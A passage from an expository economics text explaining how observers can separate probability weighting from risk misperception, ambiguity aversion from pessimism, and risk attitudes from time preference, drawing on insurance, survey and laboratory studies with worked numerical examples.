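*Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013), a companion paper by the insurance researchers, proposes a way to separate the two explanations. The method requires choices with more than two outcomes, where the ranking of outcomes from best to worst differs between options. Two insurance policies can provide this if a household considers them together. For example, a car claim is the worst outcome when the deductible is $1,000 on the car and $500 on the home, but a home claim is the worst when the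 deductibles are reversed.

For losses, rank-dependent utility assigns weights starting from the largest loss. Suppose the two claims have chances m1 and m2, and the household ignores the possibility of having both. The first claim's weight is then w(m1) if it has the larger deductible and w(m1 + m2) − w(m2) if it has the smaller one. A household that has only misjudged the first risk gives it the same weight in both cases.

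Under the weighting function in the researchers' simulation, if each claim has a 9.1% chance, the claim with the larger deductible gets a weight of 14.7% and the other gets only 4.2%. Suppose both deductibles are $500 and utility is linear. The household then treats raising one deductible to $1,000 as an expected cost of about $74, and cutting one to $250 as a saving of only about $11. Neither change looks attractive at ordinary prices, so the household tends to keep the deductibles equal. A household that believes each claim has a 14.7% chance would also value the increase at a cost of about $74, but it would value the cut at a saving of about $37, so it would have no special reason to keep the deductibles equal.

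The researchers simulated 5,000 households that weighted probabilities and 5,000 that had mistaken beliefs. There were four possible deductibles, from $100 to $1,000, and random error altered about a fifth of choices. The researchers adjusted utility curvature so that the two groups were, on average, about equally cautious overall. The correlation between a household's two deductibles was 0.70 in the probability-weighting group and 0.05 in the mistaken-beliefs group. They then searched for the mistaken beliefs, curvature and amount of error that best fitted the probability-weighting group's choices. Even the best fit produced a correlation of only 0.03, so mistaken beliefs could not reproduce that group's matching deductibles.

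This shows that the method can work if rank-dependent utility is the right theory, but households may not meet the method's conditions. The main deductible study assumed that people choose each policy in isolation. If they do, each choice has only two outcomes and the test cannot detect weighting. Households might also choose matching deductibles because it is simple or because an agent suggested it, which could look like weighting in the test. And if a household multiplied every small probability by the same number, the order of the outcomes would not affect its weights.

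### Measuring weights when the odds are stated

An observer can measure weighting directly, without needing a change in rank, by using gambles whose odds the person knows. Dimmock and colleagues did this in an internet survey of a representative sample of Americans, paying 2,072 people a total of $16,020 according to their choices. Each person's choices revealed their certainty equivalents for two-outcome lotteries with different chances of winning. On average, people valued a lottery at more than its expected payoff when the chance of winning was 5%, and at less when the chance was 50%.

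The researchers combined each person's answers into one measure of how strongly they overweighted extreme outcomes, and compared it with the shares the person owned. In theory, people with high scores should like individual stocks, which offer a small chance of a huge gain. Among people who owned shares, the portion held in individual stocks averaged 45%, and it was 12.7 percentage points higher for people who scored one standard deviation higher. For the median investor, the resulting lack of diversification cost about $351 a year in expected returns. People with high scores were also more likely to own no shares at all. General caution cannot explain both results, because owning no shares is the safest choice and holding individual stocks is one of the riskiest.

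People with more education, better numeracy and more financial knowledge showed slightly more weighting, the opposite of what we would expect if poor understanding of probability caused both the odd lottery choices and the odd portfolios. The results were similar when the researchers kept only people with college degrees, only those who made no mistakes on numerical questions, or only those who made no mistakes on finance questions. The researchers conclude that weighting reflects preferences, though others suspect that people misjudge even stated odds because the task is complicated.

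This is better evidence for weighting than the insurance estimates are, because the investors were told the chances of winning the lotteries. But it does not show how much of an investor's behavior comes from weighting. Someone who overweights a stated 5% chance may also overestimate the chance that a favorite company will become as successful as Apple. The researchers controlled for general optimism, but not for what each investor believed about each stock.

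### Does rank really change the weights?

The companion strategy relies on a part of the theory that experimenters can test directly. Suppose a gamble gives a 40% chance of X dollars, a 30% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z, with Z the smallest. An experimenter raises Y by $1 and asks how far Z could fall before the person is worse off overall. For someone who values every dollar equally, that drop in dollars equals the weight on Y divided by the weight on Z.

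Under the formula with g = 0.61, Y's weight is w(0.7) − w(0.4) = 0.164 when Y ranks second, and Z's weight is 0.466. The person would therefore accept a fall of 35 cents in Z. If X then drops from just above Y to just below it, Y ranks first and its weight rises to w(0.3) = 0.318. Z's weight stays the same, so the person should now accept a fall of 68 cents.

In *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2020), Bernheim and Sprenger ran a test of this kind and found no such jump. Their subjects weighted probabilities, but the order of the outcomes made no detectable difference. Separate weights imply absurd valuations for gambles with many similar prizes, and the subjects avoided these, so the 1979 version of prospect theory did not fit either. The decision theorist Peter Wakker objected that the procedure prompted people to use rules of thumb and did not measure their preferences.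 Bernheim and Sprenger published further evidence with Rebecca Royer in *Robustness of Rank-Independence in Risky Choice* (2022), and in 2023 they replied to Wakker.

Other experiments seem to support rank dependence. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* gave each subject 100 choices between lotteries and found that rank-dependent utility described a majority of subjects and expected utility described almost all the rest. But a rank-dependent model can fit choices better than expected utility simply because people weight probabilities in some way, even if rank doesn't matter. Changing one payoff so that it moves past another in the ranking is a more direct test.

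If weights do not depend on rank, the companion strategy fails because it leads the observer to mistake overweighting for overestimation. A household that gave each claim a fixed weight of 14.7%, whatever its deductible, would behave like one that believed each risk was 14.7%. Its two deductibles would be nearly uncorrelated, so the observer would conclude that the household had misjudged its risks. An adviser who acted on this conclusion would explain the true odds to a household that already knew them.

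Newer experiments cast doubt on probability weighting even for gambles with a single prize, where rank plays no part. *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?* (Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2026) reports 24,000 valuations from 800 people. Each question fixed a large prize and asked what smaller prize, with a better chance of winning, would be just as good. In some questions the smaller prize was certain, so the answer was a certainty equivalent. In others its chance was as low as 1%. The plan for the experiment, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subproportionality and Risk-Tolerance/Risk-Aversion Properties* (Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2025), describes earlier studies as covering only a narrow range of such comparisons.

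If the smaller prize has a 10% chance and the large one has a 5% chance, a risk-neutral person will name half the large prize. Someone who weights probabilities should name much more, because w(0.05) is 71% of w(0.1). The next table compares the average answers with the formula's predictions for people who value every dollar equally, all as percentages of the large prize.

| Large prize's chance, as a share of the smaller prize's | Smaller prize certain: answer | Smaller prize certain: prediction | Smaller prize has a 10% chance: answer | Smaller prize has a 10% chance: prediction |
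|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 19% | 22% | 30% |
| 50% | 42% | 42% | 41% | 71% |
| 90% | 69% | 71% | 65% | 95% |

The formula predicts the certainty equivalents very well, but its predictions are badly wrong when neither prize is certain. People's answers barely changed when both chances were a tenth as large, which suggests they responded mainly to the ratio between the chances.

The researchers also fitted a more flexible weighting function, with similar results. It gives a 5% chance a weight of 12.6% when fitted only to the nine certainty equivalents, but 1.7% when fitted to all 189 types of question.

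*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns that no prominent model explains and proposes an alternative called "upside potential." In its simplest form, a chance q of winning x dollars is worth q × x + q² × k(x), where k rises with the prize. The first term is the average payoff, and the second is a bonus for the prospect of winning something. Under this model, the effect of a 5% chance depends on the size of the prize, so a person has no single weight for that chance that an observer could compare with a belief.

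Stated odds can still help separate weighting from mistaken beliefs, but the observer has to match the gambles closely. Suppose a household acts as though its 5% chance of a claim were 11%. The observer could offer it insurance, at the same prices, against the same losses on a wheel with a visible 5% chance of landing on the losing color. If the household still acts as though the chance were 11%, its original insurance choices can be explained without mistaken beliefs. If it acts as though the chance were 5%, weighting cannot explain those choices, provided that the household treats the wheel and the insurance policy alike and does not simply dislike unknown odds. A weight measured with a different kind of gamble could give the wrong answer, as the gap between 12.6% and 1.7% shows.

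## How does dislike of unknown odds differ from pessimism?

Ambiguity aversion looks just like pessimism to an observer who sees only whether people invest in the $100 venture. To tell the two apart, the observer also has to see how people bet on it failing.

The classic example comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 by correctly betting on the color of a ball drawn from one of the urns. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) recounts that most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the urn with known proportions, both when betting on red and when betting on black.

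No single probability explains both preferences. Let R be the probability that the person assigns to drawing red from the unknown urn. The first preference requires R to be below one half, but the second requires 1 − R to be below one half, which means R must be above one half. Utility curvature can't resolve this contradiction because the prizes are the same in every bet. Probability weighting can't either, since any weighting function that rises with probability leads to the same contradiction.

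Ellsberg asked economists and decision theorists about these choices hypothetically and let them reconsider their answers. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu followed Savage's axioms, but several others knowingly broke them, including Savage himself. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colors, which Ellsberg thought no less reasonable. His original paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), describes people who act as though bad outcomes were more likely than their best estimates imply, "without actually expecting the worst."

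### Betting for and against the venture

An observer can apply the same idea to the venture, using the wheel from earlier. A person's matching probability for an event is the red share of the wheel at which they would be indifferent between betting on red and betting on the event. Suppose an ambiguity-averse person doubts that the 80% success rate applies to this venture. They think its chance of success could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, and they judge every bet by its worst case.

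| Person | Matching probability for success | Matching probability for failure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Ambiguity-averse | 50% | 10% | 60% |

Only bets on failure can distinguish the pessimist from the ambiguity-averse person. Compared with the cautious person, the pessimist likes betting on failure much more and the ambiguity-averse person likes it less. Anyone with a fixed belief, however pessimistic, will give answers for the success and failure bets that add up to 100%. Comparing each bet with the wheel also cancels out probability weighting, which would distort a comparison of dollar values.

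This test can go wrong if the person already has a stake in the event. Suppose the ambiguity-averse person values every dollar equally and already owns the venture, which is worth $50 to them in its worst case. Adding a bet that pays $100 on failure would guarantee them $100, so they would pay $50 for the bet, just as the pessimist would. The test also can't separate ambiguity aversion from the shifting kind of pessimism, in which a person thinks whichever side they bet on becomes less likely to win.

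### Separating doubt from dislike of doubt

The ambiguity-averse person in the table follows a rule called maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989. The person has a set of probabilities, Π, and values an option f at

V(f) = min over π in Π of E_π[u(f)]

where E_π is the average under the probabilities π. Suppose someone who values every dollar equally thinks that the unknown urn has between 40 and 60 red balls. A $100 bet on red is worth $40 to them, because in the worst case there are 40 red balls. A bet on black is also worth $40, because in the worst case there are 60. Either bet on the known urn is worth $50.

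Other beliefs can produce the same choices as Π, so Π may not be what the person believes. In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. A second person who follows this rule might think the urn could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100, and put 60% of the weight on the worst case and 40% on the best. This person also values each bet at $40. More generally, if one color pays x dollars and the other pays a smaller sum y, both people value the bet at 0.4x + 0.6y. We therefore can't tell from bets on the color of a ball from this urn which of them has the wider range of beliefs.

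New information could distinguish the two people. If an inspector announced that the urn has between 40 and 60 red balls, the first person would still value each bet at $40. The second person's worst case would rise to $40 and their best case would fall to $60, so they would raise their valuation of each bet to $48.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that separates beliefs from ambiguity attitude. The person has a belief μ about which probabilities are the right ones, and values an option at

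V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

The calculation finds the option's expected utility under each set of probabilities, applies the function φ to each result, then averages the transformed values using μ. If φ is a straight line, the person behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. If φ is concave, they dislike being unsure which probabilities are right.

For example, suppose someone thinks the urn is equally likely to have 10 red balls or 90. They value every dollar equally, and φ is the square root. A $100 bet on red has an expected payoff of either $10 or $90, so its value is the square of the average of √10 and √90, which is $40. A $100 bet on black is also worth $40. A more concave φ would lower both values further, toward $10. Maxmin expected utility is therefore the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion, as Klibanoff and colleagues point out.

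An observer can identify each part of this model separately, using gambles with known odds to find u and bets on the contents of the urn to find μ and φ. This person would be equally happy to bet on 10 red balls or on 90, which shows that they think the two equally likely. But they would pay only $25 for a bet on either with a $100 prize, compared with $50 for a coin toss with the same prize, and the observer can infer the curvature of φ from that difference.

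These bets can be hard to settle. Anyone can open an urn and count the balls, but whether a venture succeeds or fails doesn't reveal what its chance of success was. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derived the smooth model from preferences over ordinary bets instead. They paid special attention to people who believe that data could reveal the true probabilities.

### Measuring ambiguity aversion without knowing beliefs

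An observer who wants to measure ambiguity aversion about real events usually doesn't know what people believe about them. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, found a way around this using three events, exactly one of which must happen. The observer finds a person's matching probability for each event and for each pair of events. Let s be the average for the single events and c the average for the pairs. The two indices are

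b = 1 − s − c

a = 1 − 3 × (c − s)

If someone has fixed beliefs and treats them like known odds, the three single answers must add up to 1 and the three pair answers to 2. So s is one third, c is two thirds, and both indices, a and b, are zero, whatever the beliefs are. A positive b indicates ambiguity aversion. A positive a indicates insensitivity, which means the person's answers respond too little to differences in likelihood. Many theorists also read a as a measure of how much ambiguity the person perceives.

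The indices can distinguish the two people who could not be told apart by their bets on red and black. Suppose a new urn has 90 balls in three colors. The first person is sure that there are at least 24 of each color and still judges bets by the worst case. The second thinks any mixture is possible and still puts 60% of the weight on the worst case.

| Person | One color | Two colors | b (aversion) | a (insensitivity) |
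|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed belief (average) | 33% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow range, worst case only | 27% | 53% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Any mixture, 60% weight on worst case | 40% | 40% | 0.2 | 1 |

Baillon and colleagues' experiment found that time pressure made people more insensitive but not more averse to ambiguity. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) later extended the method to other sets of events in which the unknown beliefs cancel out.

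Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, used an adapted version with 2,177 Dutch people, in six waves from 2018 to 2021. Respondents chose between betting on a wheel and betting on how the Amsterdam stock index would change over six months, with a prize of €20. Before each person began, a computer selected the question that would count, partly to discourage people from hedging one bet with another. The table gives each event's average matching probability, how often it happened between 1999 and 2019, and how often respondents thought it had.

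| Change in the index | Bet on it | Bet against it | Sum | Actual frequency | Respondents' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of more than 10% | 36% | 52% | 88% | 24% | 31% |
| Loss of more than 5% | 36% | 56% | 92% | 28% | 22% |
| Anything in between | 56% | 42% | 98% | 48% | 47% |

An observer who saw only the bets on a loss would probably call these people pessimists, because they bet as though the loss had a 36% chance when they thought it had happened 22% of the time. But they also bet as though a large gain were more likely than they estimated. For these averages, aversion (b) is only about 0.07 and insensitivity (a) is about 0.78, so insensitivity explains much more of the pattern.

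People differ widely around these averages. Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted respondents into four groups, each with 20% to 30% of the sample: nearly neutral toward ambiguity, averse to it, seeking it, and too erratic to classify. People's attitudes were largely stable over time. Their aversion also carried over to bets on winter temperatures, but their insensitivity carried over less, which suggests that insensitivity depends partly on how much ambiguity people perceive in a subject. The averse group took the least risk with its actual investments.

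### Why asset prices show only one side

Economists often try to infer beliefs from asset prices, which combine beliefs with attitudes to risk. Suppose that investors will be able to spend $100 next year in normal times but only $80 in a slump. Let p be the chance of a slump, and let γ be their relative risk aversion, a standard measure of utility curvature. The price of a dollar paid in a slump, relative to the price of a dollar paid in normal times, is

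p/(1 − p) × (100/80)^γ

If this relative price is 0.16, investors might have a risk aversion of 5 and know that the chance of a slump is 5%. They might instead have a risk aversion of 1 and believe the chance is 11.4%. Or they might have a risk aversion of 1, think the chance is between 5% and 11.4%, and act as if it is 11.4%.

In an experiment, the observer could separate pessimism from ambiguity aversion by offering bets both for and against the same event. In the stock market, however, someone has to own every share, so investors as a group always lose from a slump. Like the ambiguity-averse person who already owned the venture, they will pay a lot for protection, which will look like pessimism. In *Fragile beliefs and the price of uncertainty*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) describe a consumer who doubts their own models and so slants probabilities pessimistically, toward a model with long-lasting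 risks to growth. This raises the price of risk.

In *Doubts or variability?* (2009), Barillas, Hansen and Sargent reinterpret the high risk aversion that Thomas Tallarini had used to explain asset prices. Because exponential utility is linked to worst-case thinking, the same number can measure how much people doubt their model of the economy. To judge whether the doubts are reasonable, the researchers ask how often someone with limited data would confuse the feared model with the original one. For example, suppose growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and people fear its average is half a point lower than their model implies. If growth is normally distributed, someone using 50 years of data to choose between the two averages would be wrong about 19% of the time, so the fear is hard to dismiss.

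Barillas and colleagues find that plausible amounts of doubt can account for most of the price of risk that asset returns seem to imply. If that price reflects risk aversion, people would give up a lot to smooth out booms and slumps. If it reflects doubt instead, it measures how much they would benefit from knowing the right model, so a government could not properly use it to value economic stability.

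Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2020), in *Robust identification of investor beliefs*, fix investors' risk aversion at 1 and look for all the beliefs that would explain observed returns without differing too much from the historical record. Infinitely many beliefs fit, so the method gives upper and lower bounds on what investors expect rather than a single estimate. In an illustration with quarterly American data from 1954 to 2016, the bounds on the expected log stock market return were below its historical average.

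Under the belief closest to the historical record, investors would also expect good conditions for buying stocks less often than they occurred. Dividends were high relative to prices in about 27% of quarters, and returns tended to be higher afterward, but under this belief such conditions would occur only 4% of the time. Chen and colleagues leave open whether such a large departure from history is plausible. They also note that the distortion could come from psychological bias or from ambiguity aversion, so even tight bounds would not show whether investors are pessimists.

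The bounds also depend on the assumed attitude to risk. Ghosh and Otsu (2025), in *Subjective Beliefs Estimators and Their Properties*, estimate both beliefs and how risk-averse investors are, but they must still assume a form for investors' risk preferences. They warn that if this form is wrong, the estimated beliefs will also reflect whatever it leaves out.

An observer could learn more from one investor's purchases at many prices. *Identification of smooth ambiguity* (Polemarchakis, Selden and Song, 2025) shows when such purchases identify risk attitude, ambiguity attitude, beliefs and the discount factor together. In one version of their model, the observer needs a safe asset and an "ambiguity free" one, which is risky, but its payoffs have the same odds under every set of probabilities the investor considers. Suppose the first of three possible states has a 50% chance, and the investor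 doesn't know how the other 50% divides between the second and third. An asset that pays $2 in the first state and $1 in either of the others is ambiguity free.

How the investor divides money between these two assets depends on their risk attitude but not on their ambiguity attitude. The investor's choices between spending now and buying the safe asset reveal the discount factor and the ambiguity attitude, because this version uses the same function for ambiguity and for spending over time. Once the observer knows all this, purchases of an ambiguous asset can reveal the investor's beliefs about which probabilities are right.

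That last step can fail, for example when an investor with logarithmic utility can buy only one asset and its average log payoff is the same under two sets of probabilities. There may also be no suitable ambiguity-free asset. An asset that pays a different amount in every state can't be ambiguity free, because any doubt about the odds of the states is also doubt about the odds of its payoffs.

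## How do attitudes to risk distort estimates of patience?

An observer who wants to measure patience can ask about sure payments, where the odds seem not to matter. Suppose a person finds $86 today exactly as good as a sure $100 in a year. It is tempting to conclude that their discount factor is 0.86. But with the value of x dollars again written as x^a, the sum S that matches a sure $100 in a year satisfies S^a = d × 100^a, so

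S = 100 × d^(1/a)

Someone with a = 0.7 and d = 0.9 gives the answer $86. An observer who assumes linear utility will infer an interest rate of 16%, when the person's true rate is 11%. The extra money for waiting is added to $86, where the utility function is flatter, so it takes more dollars to make up for the same delay. Curvature can exaggerate impatience, but it can't make someone with d = 1 look impatient, because their answer is $100 whatever a is. This is why the cautious person in the venture example does not look impatient when asked about sure payments.

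The observer can correct the estimate by also asking the person to value a gamble. This person would value a 50% chance of $100 today at about $37. The observer can then calculate that a = log 0.5 / log 0.37, or about 0.7, and recover the true discount factor, 0.86^0.7 = 0.9.

In *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008) applied this idea to adults in Denmark. Each person chose between gambles, and also between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The researchers estimated curvature and discounting together from both sets of choices, and found significantly lower discount rates than earlier studies had.

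The correction can be very large. Cheung (2013), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, repeated the design with 81 students in Australia. Their estimated discount rate was 115% a year if utility was assumed to be linear, but 39% with the curvature implied by their choices between gambles (a = 0.43). The formula above accounts for the whole gap, since 1.39^(1/0.43) is about 2.15, which corresponds to a rate of 115%.

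However, the method attributes all caution about gambles to curvature. Suppose someone values every dollar equally but gives a 50% chance a weight of 42%, as in Tversky and Kahneman's formula. They also find $86 today as good as $100 in a year, so their true interest rate is 16%. They value the coin toss at $42. The observer infers from this that a = 0.8 and "corrects" the rate to 13%, even though this person's utility has no curvature.

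### Do people value sure and risky payments differently?

Even without probability weighting, the correction works only if the same function governs gambles and delays. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, proposed a method that needs no gambles. In a convex time budget, a person divides a sum between two dates, and every dollar they leave for the later date earns interest at a rate r. Someone with linear utility would put everything on one date. Someone with a below 1 spreads the money so that

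later payment / sooner payment = [d × (1 + r)]^(1/(1 − a))

If d = 0.9 over the delay, a person splits the money evenly at an interest rate of 11%, whatever a is. At 20%, someone with a = 0.7 takes 1.3 times as much later as sooner, while someone with a = 0.95 takes 4.7 times as much. So we can infer d from the rate at which they split evenly, and a from how sharply they respond to other rates.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) then added risk in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*. If the sooner payment arrives with probability p1 and the later one with probability p2, discounted expected utility multiplies the term in brackets by p2/p1. Only this ratio matters, so cutting both probabilities from 100% to 50% should not affect people's choices.

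They tested this with 80 undergraduates in San Diego, who each made 84 decisions. In each decision, a student divided 100 tokens between a check due in a week and another due four or eight weeks after that. Each token put toward the later check was worth 20 cents, and each put toward the sooner check was worth between 14 and 20 cents. When the payments were risky, separate die rolls immediately decided whether each check would be sent.

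Halving the chance of receiving each payment changed the allocations of 85% of the students. With sure payments, 81% of allocations put everything on one date, but with risky payments only 26% did. The estimated discount rate was about 30% a year in both cases, while utility curvature was slight for the sure payments and substantial for the risky ones. If that is right, an observer who estimates curvature from gambles and applies it to sure payments will overcorrect and make the person look more patient than they are.

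Simple probability weighting cannot explain this result, because both payments were equally likely and any weight would cancel. Andreoni and Sprenger proposed that people directly prefer certainty. Students put about 15 percentage points more of the budget on the sooner payment when it had a 100% chance and the later one had an 80% chance than when the chances were 50% and 40%. When the later payment was the certain one, there was a similar shift toward the later date. Discounted expected utility predicted choices well when neither payment was certain.

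But separate die rolls give people a reason to spread their money across both dates. A student who splits the tokens has a 75% chance of getting at least one check, compared with 50% for a student who puts everything on one date. Discounted expected utility adds up the value of each date separately, so it leaves out this benefit, but people might care about it. Cheung repeated the experiment with 63 students and added a condition in which one roll decided both payments. Compared with their choices under certainty, students moved an average of 30 tokens when there were two rolls and 15 when there was one. The wish to diversify therefore explains about half of the effect.

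In Cheung's other experiment, where students had to choose one payment or the other and so couldn't diversify, the effect disappeared. The corrected discount rate was 39.1% for sure payments and 38.8% for payments with a 50% chance of being made.

Other critics disputed the interpretation. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015), in a comment also titled *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, showed that rank-dependent weighting does predict diversification if people weight the risks of the two checks as a single portfolio. Schmidt, in *Risk Preferences may be Time Preferences*, objected that the original analysis confuses income with consumption. A student with some savings can spend the same amount each week whichever check is larger. Even with a single utility function, that student would take all the sure money on whichever date paid more, but split risky money between the dates to make it safer.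 In their reply, Andreoni and Sprenger (2015) maintained that measures of risk preference can't substitute for measures of the desire for smooth payments over time, and argued that the comments supported their position.

The estimates also depend heavily on the statistical method. Fitting the average allocation gives a discount rate of 59%, but most of Cheung's students put all their sure money on one date or the other, so the average describes almost none of them. Harrison, Lau and Rutström's method, which fits the whole spread of choices, gives 99% for the same decisions and implies that a is above 1. They consider such a curve implausible and suspect that many people did not understand the task.

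### When waiting is itself a risk

In all of these calculations, the observer assumes that a "sure" payment is certain to arrive. But people may doubt that it will, and their doubt looks like impatience. If a person believes that a promise has a constant chance h of being broken each year, they multiply the value of a payment t years away by (1 − h)^t as well as d^t, so they act as if their discount factor were d × (1 − h). A perfectly patient person who thinks every promise has a 10% chance of being broken each year will make the same choices as a trusting person with a discount factor of 0.9.

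If a trusted bank guaranteed the payment, only the first person would stop discounting it, which would separate the two. Andreoni and Sprenger tried to remove doubt about payment by having students address their own envelopes and giving them a professor's business card in case a check didn't come. In a companion survey, all 80 students said they expected to be paid.

As Epper and Fehr-Duda point out in *Risk in Time* (2024), a known, constant risk makes people look more impatient but does not make their impatience depend on the date. Uncertainty about the size of the risk does make it depend on the date. Sozou's 1998 theory, which Epper and Fehr-Duda list among explanations of why patience rises with delay, relies on this effect. Suppose a perfectly patient person thinks a payer's promises fail at a rate of either 10% or 50% a year, with each rate equally likely. The chance that a promise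 survives t years is (0.9^t + 0.5^t)/2. The table shows how much the person values a payment at the end of a given year compared with one at the start.

| Extra year of waiting | Chance the payer is the reliable kind, if the promise still stands | Weight on waiting the extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Now to year 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| Year 1 to year 2 | 64% | 0.76 |
| Year 4 to year 5 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Year 10 to year 11 | 99.7% | 0.90 |

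An unreliable payer will probably default early, so a promise that has lasted ten years almost certainly comes from a reliable one. If the yearly failure rate λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging the probability of lasting t years, exp(−λt), over λ gives exactly 1/(1 + kt), the standard formula for hyperbolic discounting.

If this person has linear utility, they will take $100 now over $140 in a year, because the $140 is worth only $98 to them. But they will choose $140 in eleven years over $100 in ten. Someone with present bias, who puts extra weight on the immediate moment, might make the same two choices. An observer could tell the two people apart by returning after ten years. The present-biased person would now want the $100 immediately, while the doubtful person, having learned that the payer is reliable, would value the $140 at about $126 and still choose to wait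 for it.

### How probability weighting can imitate present bias

Someone who knows the risk exactly can still seem present-biased if they weight probabilities. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, study a model that Yoram Halevy published in 2008. An immediate payment is certain, every later payment has a constant risk of failing, and the person applies a weighting function w to its chance of surviving. A payment t years away therefore gets a weight of

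d^t × w((1 − h)^t)

Epper and Fehr-Duda illustrate the model with a 20% risk per period and the function w(p) = exp(−√(−log p)). For a person with d = 1, the first year of waiting then cuts a payment's value by 38%. The second year cuts the remaining value by 18%, and the eleventh by 7%. The first year has the largest effect because it makes a certain payment risky, while later years only make a risky payment somewhat riskier.

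This person does change plans. When year ten arrives, the payment due that day is certain, and the weight on waiting one more year falls from 93% back to 62%. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that in this model, present bias of this kind is equivalent to the certainty effect, an extra attraction to sure outcomes. The effect requires w(p × q) to exceed w(p) × w(q) for any two chances below 100%. People who follow expected utility stay consistent over time. An observer who sees only choices between dated rewards can't tell whether someone chose a reward because it was immediate or because it was certain.

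One way to separate attitudes to risk from patience is to make the immediate reward risky too. In a 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, some groups chose between 100 guilders now and 110 in four weeks, while others chose between the same amounts with both payments delayed by 26 weeks. Some groups had only a 90% or 50% chance of getting whichever reward they chose.

| Chance of payment | Chose 100 now | Chose 100 in 26 weeks |
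|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 37% |
| 90% | 54% | 25% |
| 50% | 39% | 33% |

Cutting both chances equally removed most of the preference for immediate money in the first column. It should have had no effect there if people simply gave extra weight to the present. The change suggests that much of what looked like present bias was caution about the future.

The same explanation predicts that people will seem less cautious about delayed gambles. Suppose a gamble pays $200 or $100 with equal probability. If it is certain to pay out immediately, the function above gives the larger prize a weight of 43%. If it pays after two periods, each with a 20% risk that it fails and pays nothing, the chance of getting any money is 64% and the chance of getting $200 is 32%. An observer who overlooks the risk of failure will measure the weight on the larger prize as w(0.32)/w(0.64), or 67%, and may conclude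 that the person enjoys risk.

Epper and Fehr-Duda found that people who report more uncertainty about the future also behave as if future payments were less likely to be paid out. In *Risk and time preferences interaction*, Somasundaram and Eli (2022) found that people barely respond to delay when their chance of a gain is small, and respond more as the chance rises. They estimated lower discount rates when they allowed for this interaction.

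There are two reasons for doubt, however. The model works only if choices change when both probabilities shrink in proportion, but in experiments by Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger, people's choices barely changed when both probabilities fell to a tenth. It is also unclear how much present bias there is to explain in choices about money. In a later study, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues found no evidence for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the usual model of present bias, and only modest evidence for other departures from a constant discount rate.

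### Separating caution from willingness to shift spending

Standard discounted utility is also limited because one number in its utility function, a, determines both how much a person dislikes gambles and how readily they move spending between dates when interest rates change. This limitation remains even when payments are secure and nobody weights probabilities. Economists measure this readiness to move spending with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which in this model is 1/(1 − a), the exponent in the formula for dividing a budget.

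Suppose someone values a coin toss for $100 at $25, so that a is 0.5. If d is 0.9 and the interest rate is 20%, the theory requires them to take only 1.17 times as much at the later date as at the earlier one. There is no obvious reason why their attitude to gambles should determine how they spread their spending over time. Only one of a gamble's possible outcomes will happen, while all the dates in a spending plan will arrive. A person could hate gambling and still be happy to live cheaply for a year to spend more the next.

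In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed preferences that use a separate number for each purpose. When a person spends c now and an uncertain amount x later, the calculation has two steps.

1. Replace the uncertain amount with its certainty equivalent, CE = (E[x^a])^(1/a). Only the attitude to risk matters here.
2. Combine the two dates as W = [c^ρ + d × CE^ρ]^(1/ρ). The elasticity of substitution is now 1/(1 − ρ).

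If ρ equals a, the formula ranks options the same way as ordinary discounted utility. If the person above instead has ρ = 0.9, they still value the coin toss at $25 but choose to receive 2.16 times as much money at the later date as at the sooner one.

When both payments are sure, the correct exponent for the curvature correction is ρ, so this person finds $89 today as good as $100 in a year. An observer who makes no correction infers an interest rate of 12.4%, close to the true 11.1%, while one who corrects with a = 0.5 from the coin toss infers 6%. Cheung's finding that risk did not affect choices between single payments can't rule out this error. Epstein–Zin preferences also predict no effect there, since an equal chance of failure reduces the value of both payments in the same proportion.

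Epstein–Zin preferences do predict that people will diversify between separate die rolls. Suppose the person with a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 can have $20 on one date or $10 on each of two dates, close enough together that d is 1. The person learns the results of the rolls immediately, so we first value each possible pair of checks and then take the certainty equivalent. The table gives the equally good sure sum on a single date.

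| How the payments are decided | $20 on one date | $10 on each date |
|---|---|---|
| Both certain | $20.00 | $21.60 |
| One roll, 50% chance of both | $5.00 | $5.40 |
| Separate rolls, 50% chance each | $5.00 | $7.52 |

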